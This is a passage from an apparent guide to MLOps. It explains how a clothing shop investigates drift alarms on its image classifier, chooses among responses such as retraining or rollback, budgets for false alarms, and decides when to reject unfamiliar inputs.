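The shop first checks the pipeline, meaning all the steps between the camera and the prediction. It looks at whether the model, the preprocessing or a configuration changed shortly before the alarm, whether the number of pictures dropped, and whether the ten fixed pictures still get their usual scores. One team in the focus groups needed about two weeks to trace a fault to a changed configuration in its data import. Another team had an automatically generated graph of its data flow and quickly saw which filter had removed the missing samples.

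If the pipeline is in order, the shop compares flag rates across segments and assigned labels to find where they have risen. A reviewer then looks at about 30 flagged pictures from there, along with some random ones. If a tenth of the flagged pictures show a new product, a sample of 30 will include at least one of them 96% of the time, but three or more only 59% of the time. A reviewer who sees a single odd picture should therefore look at more before dismissing it.

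The last check is to label a random sample of all recent pictures and, if the affected segment is small, a second sample from that segment. A couple of hundred labels are enough to detect a large fall in accuracy. The shop can then choose among four responses.

| What the checks show | Response |
|---|---|
| The cause is known and accuracy has not suffered | Wait, and update the reference set if the change will last |
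| Accuracy has fallen in one segment or for one label | Restrict use and send those inputs to staff |
| Accuracy has fallen and the change will last | Retrain on labelled examples of the new inputs |
| The fall began with a new release | Roll back to the previous version |

Rolling back would not help with boots, because the older model wasn't trained on them either. Retraining would help, but the shop first has to collect labelled examples of boots and add a boot class if there isn't one. Until then, if the network labels most boots as sneakers, staff can check every item it labels a sneaker.

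Automatic retraining after every alarm is risky. One team told Leest and colleagues that its model sometimes learns from a passing event and then performs worse when the pattern disappears. A shop that retrained during a two-week sale might get a model that predicts far too many bags for the following month.

Every alarm takes someone's time, including false ones. If the shop runs three-sigma charts for three signals in each of 100 segments, it should expect about 300 false alarms a year. At one hour each, that is about two months of work for one person. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reports that repeated alerts requiring no action lead some teams to ignore or disable their monitors. One team in the focus groups got a cleaner signal by reacting only when several measures changed together, such as missing values in an input field and a shift in the predictions.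 This reduces false alarms most when the measures vary independently, but it misses a new product that changes only one of them.

The shop should name a person to receive each alarm and record the cause they find. After a few months, it will know what share of its alarms led to action and can adjust the thresholds accordingly.

### Rejecting single inputs

Once each input has a score, the system can also withhold predictions for inputs with high scores. This is a separate decision from monitoring drift, because a false flag in a drift monitor only adds slightly to a count, whereas automatic rejection loses a prediction with every false flag.

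Suppose the hypothetical detector processes a million pictures a day, of which 1% are unfamiliar. It rejects 6,000 unfamiliar pictures and 49,500 familiar ones. If the network labels about 92% of familiar pictures correctly, and the detector rejects correctly and incorrectly labeled ones at the same rate, the shop loses about 45,000 correct labels a day to stop 6,000 unfamiliar pictures.

If staff can check only 2,000 rejected pictures a day, the threshold for rejecting a picture has to be much higher than the threshold for detecting drift with the same signal. With bell-shaped scores of equal width, the false positive rate can be at most about 0.09%, and at that rate the detector catches only 11% of the boots.

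An error budget states in advance what share of familiar inputs the system may reject, what share of unfamiliar ones it may let through, and how many rejections a day the staff can handle. Bajaj proposes separate budgets for decision-critical, customer-facing, internal and experimental uses. The budget also has to cover the day a camera fails and the detector flags every picture, because automatic rejection would then stop the whole service.

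The system also needs a safe way to handle rejected inputs. Ferreira and colleagues treat detection and recovery as separate design questions. They point out that a car that stops for every object its sensors detect would be too cautious to be useful. They add that when an input belongs to a new class, recovery should not depend on a better prediction. The clothing network will not recognise a boot on a second attempt, so the picture has to go to a person or a general "unsorted" page.

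If the shop rejects pictures automatically, it should draw its random samples before the rejection step. Samples drawn afterwards would lack the most unusual pictures, so the flag rate would be too low and the measured accuracy would probably be too high.
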